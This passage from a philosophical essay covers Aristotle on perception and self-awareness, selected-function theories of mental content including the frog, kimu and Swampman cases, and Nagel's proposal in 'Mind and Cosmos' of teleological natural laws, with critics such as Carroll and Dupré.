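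Aristotle's texts pose problems for Burnyeat's interpretation. Twomey (2012), in *Burnyeat on Spiritual Change*, points out that Aristotle seems at times to describe bodily changes that at least accompany particular acts of perception. Aristotle also asks what smelling is *besides* being affected by an odour, since air takes on odours but does not perceive them. Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, argues that "besides" makes sense only if the animal undergoes the same kind of change as the air, and something more. Burnyeat later accepted that the air and the animal undergo the same sort of change, but his *De Anima II 5* still denies that this change is an ordinary alteration.

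Sorabji's reading faces a difficulty that the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias noticed. We can see black and white at the same time, but nothing can be both black and white in the same respect at once. Alexander also observed that people's eyes do not turn white when they look at something white.

In *The Spirit and the Letter*, Caston proposes a reading between these two. Aristotle thought that an object's colour depends on a proportion of black to white, and Caston suggests that the eye takes on this proportion without necessarily taking on the colour. The same proportion could exist between another pair of opposites, much as the groove in a record preserves the pattern of a sound without being loud. This fits Aristotle's description of a sense as "a certain ratio or power", which is destroyed by too strong a stimulus, just as a lyre's tuning is destroyed by violent plucking.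 Caston's reading seems to fit the texts best of the three.

This still does not explain why the eye's having a proportion should amount to seeing, since the groove in a record preserves proportions in the music without hearing it. Caston himself suggests in his 2002 paper that receiving form without matter may be necessary for perception but not sufficient, because wax and mirrors might do it without perceiving anything. When Aristotle asked what more there is to smelling, he answered only that smelling is perceiving, which comes close to repeating the question.

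### Perceiving that we see

Someone who sees a blue sky is usually also aware of seeing it. Aristotle asked whether this awareness comes from sight itself or from another sense. Another sense would have to perceive both the seeing and the blue, so two senses would have the same object. We would also need a third sense to perceive the second, and so on without end, unless some sense perceived itself. If some sense does perceive itself, he concluded, we may as well say that sight does.

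Caston takes the argument to be mainly about acts of perceiving, not about the senses as capacities. On his reading, a single act of seeing is about the sky and also, less prominently, about itself. He cites Aristotle's remark in the *Metaphysics* that perception is always of something else, but of itself "on the side". This self-awareness differs from introspection, in which a person deliberately turns her attention to her own state of mind.

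Caston thinks this gives Aristotle an advantage over present-day theories on which a mental state is conscious because another mental state is about it. Critics of those theories ask why a thought about a mental state should make that state conscious, when a thought about a stone does not make the stone conscious. As Caston reads Aristotle, a mental state is conscious because it is about itself, and a stone cannot be about anything.

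If this is correct, Aristotle had a rather good theory of how consciousness is structured. But the theory starts with perceiving and adds that perceiving is among its own objects. To explain awareness in simpler terms, Aristotle would have to describe perceiving without assuming awareness, and he does not seem to have tried. In a passage of the *Physics* that Caston relies on, Aristotle distinguished animals from lifeless things partly by saying that an animal is "not unaware" of being affected through its senses. Caston allows that Aristotle was not mainly concerned with whether subjectivity is irreducible, but believes the account leaves room for a naturalistic explanation of the mind.

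Aristotle worried that if we perceive our own seeing by sight, the seeing must have a colour, and he replied that what sees is "in a way coloured". Caston takes this to refer to the felt quality of seeing blue, as distinct from the blue of the sky. Caston (2023) warns in *Aristotle on the Appearance of Color & Other Perceptibles* that Greek philosophers very rarely discussed the felt character of experience as a subject in its own right, so interpreters mostly have to infer what they thought about it. He still thinks one scholar exaggerated in 1966 by saying that the Greeks could not even recognise the mind-body problem.

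In *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness*, Trubowitz (2025) doubts that the passage is about mental states. He argues that "sight" here means the eye, as it does in Aristotle's work on dreams, and that "seeing" means the eye taking on colour. A person lost in thought may stare at a wall without noticing it, even though her eyes have taken on its colour. On this reading, we perceive that we see when we notice that a coloured object is before our eyes. We do not observe an inner picture, just as someone who hears a bell through the air does not hear the sound of the air.

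If Trubowitz is right, Aristotle said even less about subjective experience than Caston supposes. On both readings, though, awareness is part of what distinguishes perception from other changes. For Trubowitz, the difference between a coloured eye and a perception is that the animal is conscious of the colour. Identifying that difference does not by itself explain how a body becomes conscious of anything.

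### Whether Aristotle had the modern problem

David Charles (2021), in *The Undivided Self*, argues that Aristotle shows how to "dissolve, rather than solve" the mind-body problem. According to Reece's review, Charles thinks that the explanatory gap appears only if one defines the mental without mentioning the body and the bodily without mentioning the mind. One then has to explain why a desire for revenge goes with hot blood. For Aristotle, anger is a single thing, a boiling-of-the-blood sort of desire for revenge. Charles holds that one cannot say what kind of desire anger is without mentioning the body, or separate off a purely physical component that would be left if the desire were taken away. This is a stronger claim than that the desire and the boiling always occur together, and he makes it about perception too.

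Charles's main argument is that anything that causes bodily effects because of what it is, not by accident, must itself be bodily by definition. A builder's skill, for example, produces walls of brick and timber, so its definition has to mention such materials. Desire likewise moves an animal's limbs because of what it is, by heating a substance in the animal's body. If desire and perception move animals in this way, their definitions must mention matter too. This would explain how a desire for revenge can itself move an arm, without a separate physical cause also moving it.

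Reece objects that theoretical thinking may be an exception to Charles's principle. Aristotle seems to say that such thinking has no bodily organ, and Charles is reluctant to call it inseparable from matter. But thinking about geometry regularly brings a pleasure that Charles presumably counts as bodily. If the thinking causes the pleasure, then something without matter in its definition has a bodily effect, and the principle is false.

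Even if the principle is true, it shows at most that anger must be bodily, and does not explain why a bodily process should be anger. A physician can measure the heat around a patient's heart without knowing whether he wants revenge or has a fever. Charles can reply that the heat in anger is of a different kind, which we cannot fully describe without mentioning the desire for revenge. But that leaves open what makes this heat different, and calling it the kind found in anger explains little.

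Aristotle does not solve the modern problem on any of these readings, though in a sense he did not face it, because he never worked with a description of bodies that left out colours, smells and feelings, as Galileo and Descartes later did. He seems to have taken perceptual awareness as a basic capacity of certain living bodies, whether or not a material change always accompanies its exercise, and to have used it to explain other things, such as why animals have eyes and why part of the eye is transparent.

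His appeal to purpose depends on the same starting point. He explains why there are eyes by saying that they are for seeing, so he assumes that seeing exists. Before making the same assumption, someone who accepts the modern description of matter would have to show that it leaves out something about living bodies, and that what it leaves out accounts for their experience.

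## Functions given by natural selection, and what they explain about minds

Many philosophers agree with Aristotle that eyes are for seeing, but they think eyes have this purpose because of how they evolved. Aristotle saw the survival of animals whose parts happened to suit them as an alternative to purpose, while these philosophers see it as the source of purpose. Their account adds no new laws or basic powers to physics. It requires only a long history in which some animals left more offspring than others, and they hope to explain the mind in the same way.

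### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, even though doctors find the noise useful. Tugby thinks a theory of function should explain this difference. He thinks it should also explain the difference between failing to perform a function, as a defective heart does when it does not pump, and not having that function, as is the case with a kidney.

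In 1973 Larry Wright defined functions much as he defined goals: X has the function Z if X results in Z, and X is there because it does. Hearts circulate blood, and animals have them for that reason, so circulating blood is their function. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise isn't why animals have them. As the handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* explains, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, not because they made a sound.

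The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with Wright's formula. A stopped heart no longer circulates blood, so under the first condition it seems to lose the function it is failing to perform. The second condition counts too many effects as functions, as with the ice that keeps its own crevice open. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps his hand clenched, the function of his grip would be to conduct electricity. Wright later conceded this and required the result to be beneficial, which in evolution means helping the organism survive and reproduce.

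Other philosophers dropped the first condition and described the history in more detail. Under Ruth Millikan's 1984 definition, roughly, a heart has the function of pumping if three things are true.

1. The heart belongs to a family of things that descend from one another by reproduction, and some members of the family have had a certain feature, such as valves, while others have lacked it.
2. Members with the feature have tended to pump blood more often than members without it.
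3. This correlation helps to explain why the family survived and spread, and so why this heart exists.

Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gave a definition closer to the language of biologists. On this definition, a heart's function is whatever hearts did that helped the animal's ancestors and their relatives leave descendants, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for hearts.

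On both definitions, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that definitions without history handle such cases badly. Robert Cummins proposed the main rival theory in 1975. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to the workings of a larger system, and a stopped heart contributes nothing. Some of his supporters reply that "abnormal" just means statistically unusual, and others that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction.

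A penguin's flippers descend from wings, which natural selection once favoured for flight, so several philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. The account also risks circularity, because if a heart is by definition something with the function of pumping, we cannot identify earlier hearts without already knowing their function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg answered that we can trace the line of inheritance and then divide it where selection for pumping started and stopped, without first knowing what anything is for.

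Saying that a heart is *supposed* to pump therefore describes its past and implies nothing about what anybody ought to do. This standard is weaker than the one many people associate with purpose, but it is enough to distinguish a good heart from a bad one.

### How a brain state can be mistaken

Thoughts are about things, and they can be wrong. Both facts are puzzling if a thought is a state of the brain, because a brain state just has causes and effects. If a brain state were about whatever causes it, every apparent error would turn out to be correct. Suppose Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat, but on this view the state was about cats-or-small-foxes all along, so she has made no mistake.

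Selected functions offer a solution. If Joan's state has the function of occurring when a cat is there, then this time it occurred without performing its function, like a heart that misses a beat. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleological theories of mental content. A state's "content" is how it represents things as being.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed one version in the 1980s. In his sense of the word, a state can "indicate" only what is actually the case. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it, and Dretske proposed that states with such a function are representations.

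Dretske tested the proposal on bacteria that live in the sea and cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to the oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Dretske noticed that whether this is a mistake in nature, made without any help from a mind, depends on how we describe the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they indicate it wrongly. But if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly even though the bacteria die.

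### What the frog's eye tells it

The standard example of this difficulty is a frog that snaps at flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, because its visual system responds to anything small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection does not entitle us to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for food. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for its ancestors, and their history would not settle which of the two the signal in its brain is about.

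Even if the two did not coincide so neatly, the signal would have helped frogs through a chain of effects. It responded to a dark speck, which led to a catch, then a meal, and eventually offspring. Natural selection favoured the mechanism for all of these effects, so its history does not obviously single out one of them.

Millikan answers by looking at the system that *uses* the signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. Likewise, the frog's tongue has the function of getting food, and it did this in the past only when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here, now", which is true of an edible beetle but false of the pellet.

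Neander looked instead at the system that *produces* the signal. A frog's eye cannot respond to how nutritious something is, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. It favoured eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things because such things were often edible. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and the frog that snaps at the pellet has seen it correctly. The signal can still be wrong, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

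Others have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar thinks the signal means small, dark, moving food, and Manolo Martínez thinks it refers to the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, which would be flies. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the matter unsettled. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and adds that we have no reason to expect the same vagueness in human beliefs.

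Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary animals called kimus makes the choice harder. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red triggers. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorfs here. Yet a kimu might not recognise a snorf, and would join a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag in their midst. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

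For perception, Neander's answer seems better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it fits the usual scientific view of vision, on which the brain represents the surface features of things before it represents what they are good for. But it will not cover every thought, since thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow. Both theories explain, without assuming that anything has a mind, how a physical state can be mistaken, though they differ on which cases count as mistakes.

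### A thinker without a past

If having thoughts depends on history, a creature with no history has no thoughts. Donald Davidson illustrated this with a thought experiment in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. No one can tell the difference, but Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and cannot recognise anyone, since he has never met anyone before.

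Davidson was concerned with the replica's lack of personal experience. Millikan had told a similar story three years earlier to make a point about evolution, and in *On Swampkinds* (1996) she defended the same conclusion. Swampman's brain does not descend from brains that natural selection favoured for thinking, so thinking is not its function. She wrote that "an activity is not thinking if it exists for no purpose at all."

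Many people find this hard to believe, but Millikan tried to show that the dispute is about more than the word "thinking". Scientists study what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by examining a few. Humans are a real kind because they have copied their genes from a common stock and have faced similar pressures. Davidson and Swampman belong to a different real kind, whose members have exactly the same inner structure, so we could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But the only real kind that includes both Swampman and the rest of us is the one that includes every physical object. We can predict that Swampman will salivate at the smell of food only because we know that he matches Davidson, who is human. On this view, psychologists who study human belief are not studying Swampman,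 just as chemists who study water are not studying other clear liquids.

She also asked what Swampman's thoughts could be about. The fact that he would greet Davidson's wife if she came in does not show that he is thinking of her, because he would also greet a perfect double of hers from Australia. If we exclude the double because she is too far away, we need to say how far is too far, and whether his thoughts would change if she travelled closer. Davidson's case does not raise this problem, since he married one of the two women and never met the other.

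This second argument seems stronger than the first. It shows that some thoughts, such as those about particular people, depend on the past, but not that all thoughts do. Swampman might still be able to think that seven is prime.

The paper *What really lives in the swamp* accepts that Swampman cannot serve as an example of the kind of thinker that scientists study, but uses him to test whether explanations in cognitive science depend on history. Neuroscientists sometimes destroy part of an animal's brain, and if the animal performs a task as well as before, they infer that the task did not require that part. Similarly, we can imagine removing a person's history while leaving everything else in place. If cognitive scientists' explanations of his behaviour would still work, then they never depended on his history. Bence Nanay instead defines functions without reference to the past, as effects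 that *would* help the organism survive and reproduce. On this definition, Swampman's heart and brain have functions as soon as he exists, though critics doubt that it captures what biologists mean by "function".

### Koons's argument from the norms of thought

Robert Koons agrees with Millikan that thought depends on biological purpose but denies that natural selection can supply it. Part of his argument, developed with Alexander Pruss, targets functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does. Functionalists have to say something like "anyone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry would take an umbrella." But suppose a woman is wearing a bomb that will explode if she ever has that belief and that desire together. She never does, so the bomb never goes off and she can still have beliefs. Yet it is false that she would take an umbrella if she had both, because the bomb would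 explode first. Injury and illness raise the same problem in real life, since a fully paralysed person can think perfectly well. The definition therefore has to say what a believer would *normally* do, which requires a standard of normal functioning.

Koons thinks that knowledge also requires such standards. Suppose a student derives Pythagoras's theorem by valid steps, but takes each step only because a Ouija board approves it. She reaches the right answer but doesn't know that the theorem is true. To know it, she would have to take the steps *because* they are valid.

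Koons argues that these standards cannot come from social convention, because people need to have thoughts before they can agree on anything. He also rejects the view that minds are separate from bodies, which leaves biological purpose as the source. That purpose is either a basic feature of living things or a product of natural selection. Koons believes it is basic, and he has several objections to the natural selection account.

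One objection is that we cannot say what counts as reproduction without mentioning functions. A billionaire who fills barrels with copies of his own DNA has not had trillions of children, because DNA in a barrel does not function as a gene. Neander and Rosenberg's procedure seems to answer this objection, because it follows the mechanisms by which parents pass traits to offspring, and the barrels are not part of any such line of inheritance.

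Koons also imagines an environment in which a species survives only because its members reason badly, perhaps by believing whatever they wish were true. If natural selection sets the standards of thought, then wishful thinking would be good reasoning for them, which is absurd. A defender of selection can reply that these creatures' beliefs would still be false. A rabbit's alarm system works as it should even though most of its alarms are false, because missing a fox is worse for the rabbit than running unnecessarily. This is a good reply, but if a mind can work exactly as natural selection favoured and still reason badly, then selected functions do not determine what good reasoning is, though they may determine what a belief is about, and so whether it is true.

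He also doubts that selection could have made people reliable about infinite numbers or the laws of physics, since such knowledge was of no use to their ancestors. The usual answer is that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. When an octopus's camouflage mechanism produces a pattern on a seabed no octopus has visited before, the pattern has the function of matching that particular seabed. People's learning mechanisms could give new concepts functions in the same way. This may explain how people can think about quarks, but it is less clear that it explains why physicists are so often right about them.

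Koons and Pruss's most elaborate objection is set on a planet like Earth. Whenever an animal there is about to die, something moves it to a distant region and leaves a duplicate corpse in its place. Nothing that happens in that region can affect the planet. In one version, the animals die when they arrive. In the other, aliens heal them, and they and their offspring live and breed there forever. Koons says that in the second version no animal ever really dies or stops reproducing, so there is no natural selection and nobody on the planet can think. But life on the planet is exactly the same in both versions, and it would be absurd if events that cannot affect the planet's inhabitants determined whether they have thoughts.

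A defender of selection can argue that selection still occurs in the second version. Animals with weak hearts still disappear from the planet early and leave fewer offspring there. The remaining hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped, no matter what happened to the animals that left. If the heart's function depends on why hearts are present in that population, the aliens don't change it.

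The first half of Koons's argument seems sound, and most of his opponents would accept it, since they also think that thought needs a standard of proper functioning. Koons bases this standard on the organism's nature, which includes powers that do not derive from those of its parts. An injured animal falls short of the standard because something is blocking one of these powers. This account supplies the standard, but it assumes powers that biologists have had no need to mention, whereas the selectionist relies on births and deaths, which everyone already accepts.

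### What it is like to have a function

So far the theory has been about thoughts, but the feeling of a burn hurts as well as representing damage to the skin. Dretske extended the theory to experience in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* states Dretske's main thesis, which is that all mental facts are facts about representation, and all facts about representation are facts about functions of carrying information.

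On Dretske's account, evolution has given sight the function of supplying information about colours, among other things, and a particular state of the visual system has the function of indicating violet. When someone is in that state, things look violet to her, and there is nothing more to what her experience is like than the properties it represents things as having. Her eye and brain can represent violet without any part of them turning violet, as Sorabji's reading of Aristotle requires, just as the word "violet" can be written in black ink. According to McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, Dretske took this to account for even the subjective features of experience. On this view, a zoologist could find out what a bat's sonar is like for the bat by discovering which properties it has the function of indicating.

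If he was right, the dispute over the frog is also a dispute about what experience is like. A kimu on its hilltop would experience red on Neander's theory of content but the absence of snorfs on Millikan's, and it is hard to imagine what that absence would look like.

The theory is most convincing as an explanation of why one experience differs from another. On this theory, seeing violet differs from seeing green because violet differs from green. It is less convincing about why there is any experience at all. Many bodily states have the function of carrying information, including those that regulate blood pressure, and we don't feel most of them. Dretske required that an experience also supply information to a system that forms beliefs. This excludes the states that regulate blood pressure, but one can still ask why supplying information to such a system should feel like anything.

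If Swampman puts his hand on a hot stove, his nerves fire as Davidson's would, and he shouts and pulls the hand away. But his nerves have no selected function, so on Dretske's theory he feels no pain. Dretske accepted this, and denied that what a creature feels depends only on its physical state at the time. His Swampman is rather like one of Chalmers's zombies, except that his physical history differs from that of a person who feels pain. Dretske could therefore hold that the physical facts determine who is in pain, as long as they include facts about evolution.

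This is consistent, but it has strange consequences. If the lightning also made a Swampwoman and the pair had children, natural selection would, after enough generations, give their descendants' nerves the function of indicating damage. At some point burns would begin to hurt, although the nerves might not have changed at all. Some philosophers think that learning can confer functions within a single life, so pain might begin earlier, but no present difference in the body would explain the first pain.

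Neander and David Papineau avoid this result by separating feeling from representation. They allow that Swampman might be conscious although none of his states is about anything. This too is hard to accept, because if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is a state about something. Their view does fit the common conviction that whether a burn hurts depends on the nerves as they are now. But if Swampman's burn hurts, the hurting would have to come from something he shares with Davidson, and not from selected functions. Those functions could still explain what Davidson's pain is for, what it is about and how it can mislead him, as when someone feels pain in an amputated foot.

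## Nagel's proposal of natural laws directed at mind

Natural selection may explain what pain is for, but it did not make it likely that the universe would contain creatures that feel pain. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Thomas Nagel proposes that some laws of nature made this likely. They would operate alongside the laws of physics and favour certain events because those events lead toward life and mind. Nagel is an atheist and does not think anybody designed these laws.

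The book's subtitle calls the "materialist neo-Darwinian conception of nature" almost certainly false. Nagel means a philosophical picture, not a scientific theory, in which physics explains chemistry, chemistry explains biology and biology explains the mind, so that a complete physics would in principle explain everything. He accepts that human beings descend from bacteria through billions of years of natural selection, but doubts that physical laws were the only ones at work.

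### The argument from intelligibility

In a critical notice of *Mind and Cosmos*, the philosopher David Yates (2013) reconstructs the argument from three premises.

1. Remarkable features of the universe, such as consciousness, reasoning and value, are intelligible, meaning that there is an explanation of them that people could understand.
2. These features do not reduce to physical facts.
3. Physics and evolutionary biology can make a feature intelligible only if it reduces to physical facts.

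If all three are true, there must be some further kind of explanation.

Nagel supports the first premise by pointing to how scientists choose between theories. When two theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the one that is simpler and makes fewer arbitrary assumptions. Nagel thinks this preference makes sense only if a theory that gives more understanding is more likely to be true. He therefore accepts a form of the principle of sufficient reason, on which things seem arbitrary only because we do not yet know what explains them. He allows for coincidences, but he thinks systematic features of the world cannot be coincidences. Consciousness, which he takes to be widespread in the animal kingdom, is a systematic feature.

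In a 2013 blog post about *Mind and Cosmos*, Sean Carroll gives a different account of why scientists prefer simple theories. He says they look for simple theories because these are the most useful, and would accept more complicated ones if no simple theory fitted the data. If Carroll is right, scientists can look for an explanation of consciousness without assuming that one exists. The first premise would then be a reasonable hope, which is too weak to support a conclusion about what laws nature must have.

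Nagel's older argument about the bat supports the second premise for consciousness. His argument about reasoning partly follows the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that help us survive day to day. That gives us little reason to trust them when we construct theories of the whole universe, and the theory of evolution is part of such a theory. So people who explain their reasoning entirely by natural selection weaken their grounds for believing that explanation. Nagel makes a related argument about value.

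Yates expects readers to find the argument about consciousness by far the most persuasive of the three. Zwick (2015), in *Mind and Life*, gives a reason to agree. He complains that Nagel uses "mental" both for experience and for information processing, which is among the problems Chalmers called easy.

The third and most distinctive premise is that physical evolution could be enough to produce consciousness and still not explain it. Nagel holds this, as he does about pain, because "merely to identify a cause is not to provide a significant explanation". His example in *Mind and Cosmos* is a pocket calculator. If someone enters 3 + 5, the circuits explain why a certain shape lights up on the display, but not why the calculator gives the *right answer*. Explaining that requires mentioning the rules of arithmetic that it follows and the designer who built it to follow them. Nagel concludes that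 an explanation of why complex animals arose is not yet an explanation of why *conscious* animals arose, even if they are the same animals. He does not conclude that consciousness has a designer.

He also argues more generally that A can explain B, and B can explain C, without A explaining C. For A to explain C, he writes, "There must be something about A itself that makes C a likely consequence". Suppose a gardener plants an oak where the soil is deepest, and the oak happens to stand above a hoard of Roman coins. The soil explains why the oak is there, and the position of the hoard explains why an oak in that spot stands above it, but it is still a coincidence that the gardener chose the spot where the coins were. If the Romans had also looked for deep soil, a single fact would explain both choices, and the match would not be a coincidence. Nagel thinks that a physical history of brains,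 combined with a separate theory of which brains are conscious, makes consciousness look like a coincidence too.

Nagel also doubts that physics can explain the history of living bodies. He asks how likely it was that chemistry alone would produce the first self-reproducing organisms, and whether accidental mutations could have supplied enough useful variation in the time available. He calls this a layman's opinion, and says defenders of intelligent design raise good questions, though he rejects their answer. These doubts provoked much of the hostility to the book. Thomas, who is generally sympathetic, finds them unconvincing because many well-established theories conflict with common sense, and because incomplete explanations in biology usually need more biology. Nagel's main argument does not depend on these doubts, so it stands even if Thomas is right.

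### Six ways to explain a mind

Nagel wants to answer both the constitutive question of why certain bodies have experiences and the historical question of how such bodies arose. He considers two kinds of answer to the constitutive question. A *reductive* answer derives an animal's experience from properties of its smallest parts. This need not be materialism, since those properties may be partly mental. On an *emergent* answer, experience appears only when matter reaches a certain complexity, and nothing about the parts explains why.

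He considers three answers to the historical question. A *causal* history involves only laws that work forward from earlier states, as the laws of physics do. A *teleological* history adds laws that favour certain outcomes, and an *intentional* history adds a being, such as God, who brought those outcomes about on purpose. Together these give six combinations.

| | Causal | Teleological | Intentional |
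|---|---|---|---|
| **Reductive** | All matter has some mental aspect, and ordinary laws happened to form it into animals | All matter has some mental aspect, and further laws favour its forming conscious animals | All matter has some mental aspect, and a designer formed it into animals |
| **Emergent** | Experience first appears in complex brains, which ordinary laws happened to produce | Experience first appears in complex brains, which further laws made likely | Experience first appears in complex brains, which a designer produced |

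Nagel objects that the emergent answers leave the crucial step unexplained. He accepts the emergence of liquidity, because the way water molecules interact explains why water flows. But if experience is something completely new, a list of which brain states go with which experiences only records what needs explaining. He writes that this kind of emergence "still seems like magic".

The reductive answers lead to panpsychism. Nagel's version is cautious, since he claims only that the basic constituents of matter have mental or "protomental" properties. These need not be experiences themselves but can combine to form them. He had already argued for panpsychism from four premises in an early essay, which *Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism* discusses.

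1. A living organism consists entirely of matter.
2. Its mental states are not physical properties, and its physical properties do not imply them.
3. It really does have these mental states.
4. A complex thing has no truly emergent properties, so all its properties derive from those of its parts and the way the parts affect one another.

If an organism has mental properties that do not derive from the physical properties of its parts, the parts must have other properties from which the mental ones derive. Since any matter could apparently become part of an animal, all matter must have these other properties.

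*Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism* suggests rejecting the third premise. On an expressivist view, someone who calls an animal conscious expresses an attitude toward it and does not describe a property it has. This view would block the argument, but it is hard to believe about one's own toothache. The fourth premise seems easier to reject, although anyone who does must accept the unexplained emergence that Nagel complains about.

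Neutral monism is the related view that mind and matter both derive from something more basic. In an earlier paper, Nagel described the basic constituents of the world as neither mental nor physical, and distinguished this from panpsychism, which he called "dualism all the way down". In *Mind and Cosmos* he describes them as both mental and physical, and accepts the name "panpsychism". Thomas reports that when the philosopher Leopold Stubenberg wrote to ask about the change, Nagel replied that the constituents would be neither *merely* physical nor *merely* mental, but necessarily both, because of some more basic character that nobody yet understands.

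Nagel acknowledges weaknesses in this view. Unlike an electron's charge, its protomental properties have no detectable effects, and the only reason to believe in them is that they would help explain consciousness. No one knows how small bits of mentality could combine into a single mind. He admits that the theory so far offers "only the form of an explanation without any content".

Nagel rejects the intentional histories partly because he does not believe in God. He also argues that if God intervened to create life or consciousness, they would have no explanation within nature. He acknowledges that this second reason does not apply to a God who set up the laws of nature and then left them alone.

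Nagel objects that the causal histories do not show why conscious animals were likely to arise. Even if every particle has protomental properties, the particles might never have formed a brain. Leidenhag (2019) notes in *Does naturalism make room for teleology?* that Nagel still concedes that a reductive causal theory would be more unified than a teleological one, if anyone could make sense of it. He also concedes that an emergent causal theory would require the smallest change to the present scientific picture.

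That leaves the teleological histories, and Nagel does not finally decide which constitutive answer to pair with them. He leans toward a reductive answer because of consciousness, but Law & Liberty's *Nagel's Cosmos* observes that our ability to reason counts against one. It is hard to imagine particles with tiny fragments of rationality that add up to a grasp of logic.

The argument by elimination depends on its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but every option has a serious gap, including the one that remains. Zwick prefers emergence, and thinks that information exists at every level of nature while experience appears only at the highest levels of organisation. He admits that present ideas about information do not explain experience, so his theory has the gap Nagel objects to, but at least it does not attribute undetectable properties to electrons.

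Leidenhag compares Nagel's view with that of the American philosopher Donald Crosby. Crosby thinks purpose is real but, unlike Nagel, he thinks it first appears with conscious beings, which emerge from matter. If he is right, purpose cannot help explain how conscious beings arose. Leidenhag argues that Crosby should take Nagel's more basic kind of teleology seriously, because it is no easier to explain how purpose emerges from matter than how mind does.

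### Laws with a bias

Nagel sets two conditions for natural teleology. The first is that the laws of physics are not fully deterministic. If the present state of the universe allowed only one future, no further law could affect what happens. The second is that some of the futures physics allows are significantly more probable than physics alone implies, "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome".

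For example, suppose the path from simple chemicals to a conscious animal had ten steps and, under the laws of physics alone, each step had a probability of 0.1 once the previous one had occurred. The probability of completing the path would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a teleological law separately raised the probability of each step to 0.95, the probability of completing the path would rise to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

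A higher probability alone does not make the law teleological. A loaded die may land on six 95 per cent of the time because of a weight inside it. If each of the ten steps were likely for its own physical reason, such as certain molecules sticking together easily, ordinary chemistry would explain the result. Nagel's law requires that the steps have no such explanation and that they are likely because of where they lead. This resembles Kodaj's extreme case, in which a rat's various movements have nothing in common except that they end at the food.

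The example also assumes a single try at each step. If, after a failure, the next try starts from the last success, ten steps with a probability of 0.1 each take only about a hundred tries on average. Natural selection preserves successes in roughly this way when they help an organism to reproduce, so multiplying the probabilities can make evolution look far less likely than it is. The calculation supports Nagel more strongly on the origin of life, because natural selection could not operate before anything reproduced. But chemical reactions on the early Earth were also repeated many times, and nobody knows how many steps there were or how probable each was.

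Thomas gives more weight to an objection from the philosopher of biology John Dupré, who denies that an explanation must show that its outcome was likely from the start. When Dupré was born, he was very unlikely to review a book by a famous philosopher one day, but this became more likely as his life went on, and how it happened is no mystery. Similarly, reasoning animals were very unlikely on a young, hot planet, but became much more likely once social animals with complex nervous systems existed.

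This seems right about improbability. But we understand the kinds of steps that made up Dupré's life, and we don't understand the step from a nervous system to an experience. If that step is what makes consciousness puzzling, consciousness would still be puzzling even if a natural law made nervous systems more likely.

### A conflict with physics

Carroll's main objection is that laws like these would change what physics predicts. He writes that "either matter obeys the laws of physics, or physics is wrong." Billions of years ago, Earth had no conscious creatures, only particles moving according to physical laws. If those laws would not have led to consciousness, the particles must have departed from them at some point. Carroll asks when this happened, how the equations for electrons should be changed, and whether energy would still be conserved.

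A teleological law that changed the probability of an outcome would conflict with physics, even though physics is already probabilistic, because physicists calculate definite probabilities. Suppose they calculate a probability of 0.1 that a molecule will fold into a shape that happens to be a step toward life, and the teleological law raises this to 0.95. A chemist who ran the reaction a thousand times would expect the shape about 100 times but see it about 950 times. No single result would break a physical law, but together the results would show that the calculation was wrong.

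Nagel could say that the bias exists only where the shape would lead to life, as it might in an ancient ocean but not in a flask. This would explain why chemists have not noticed the bias. But it would also make the law very hard to test, and the law would have to apply differently to two identical molecules because of what their surroundings made possible later.

Carroll agrees with Nagel that if consciousness is not physical, the consequences for basic science are drastic. But he takes this as a reason to believe that consciousness is physical, because physics is so well tested and Nagel has no worked-out theory to put in its place.

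A reader called Max questioned this shared assumption in the comments on Carroll's post. He suggested that experiences might match physical states exactly under some further law that doesn't change how any particle behaves. Carroll answered that such an addition would have no perceivable effect on anything, including what people say and write, so we could safely ignore it. That is true if we only want to predict how particles move, but we also need to explain why a toothache hurts, and it would hurt even if it had no effect on any particle.

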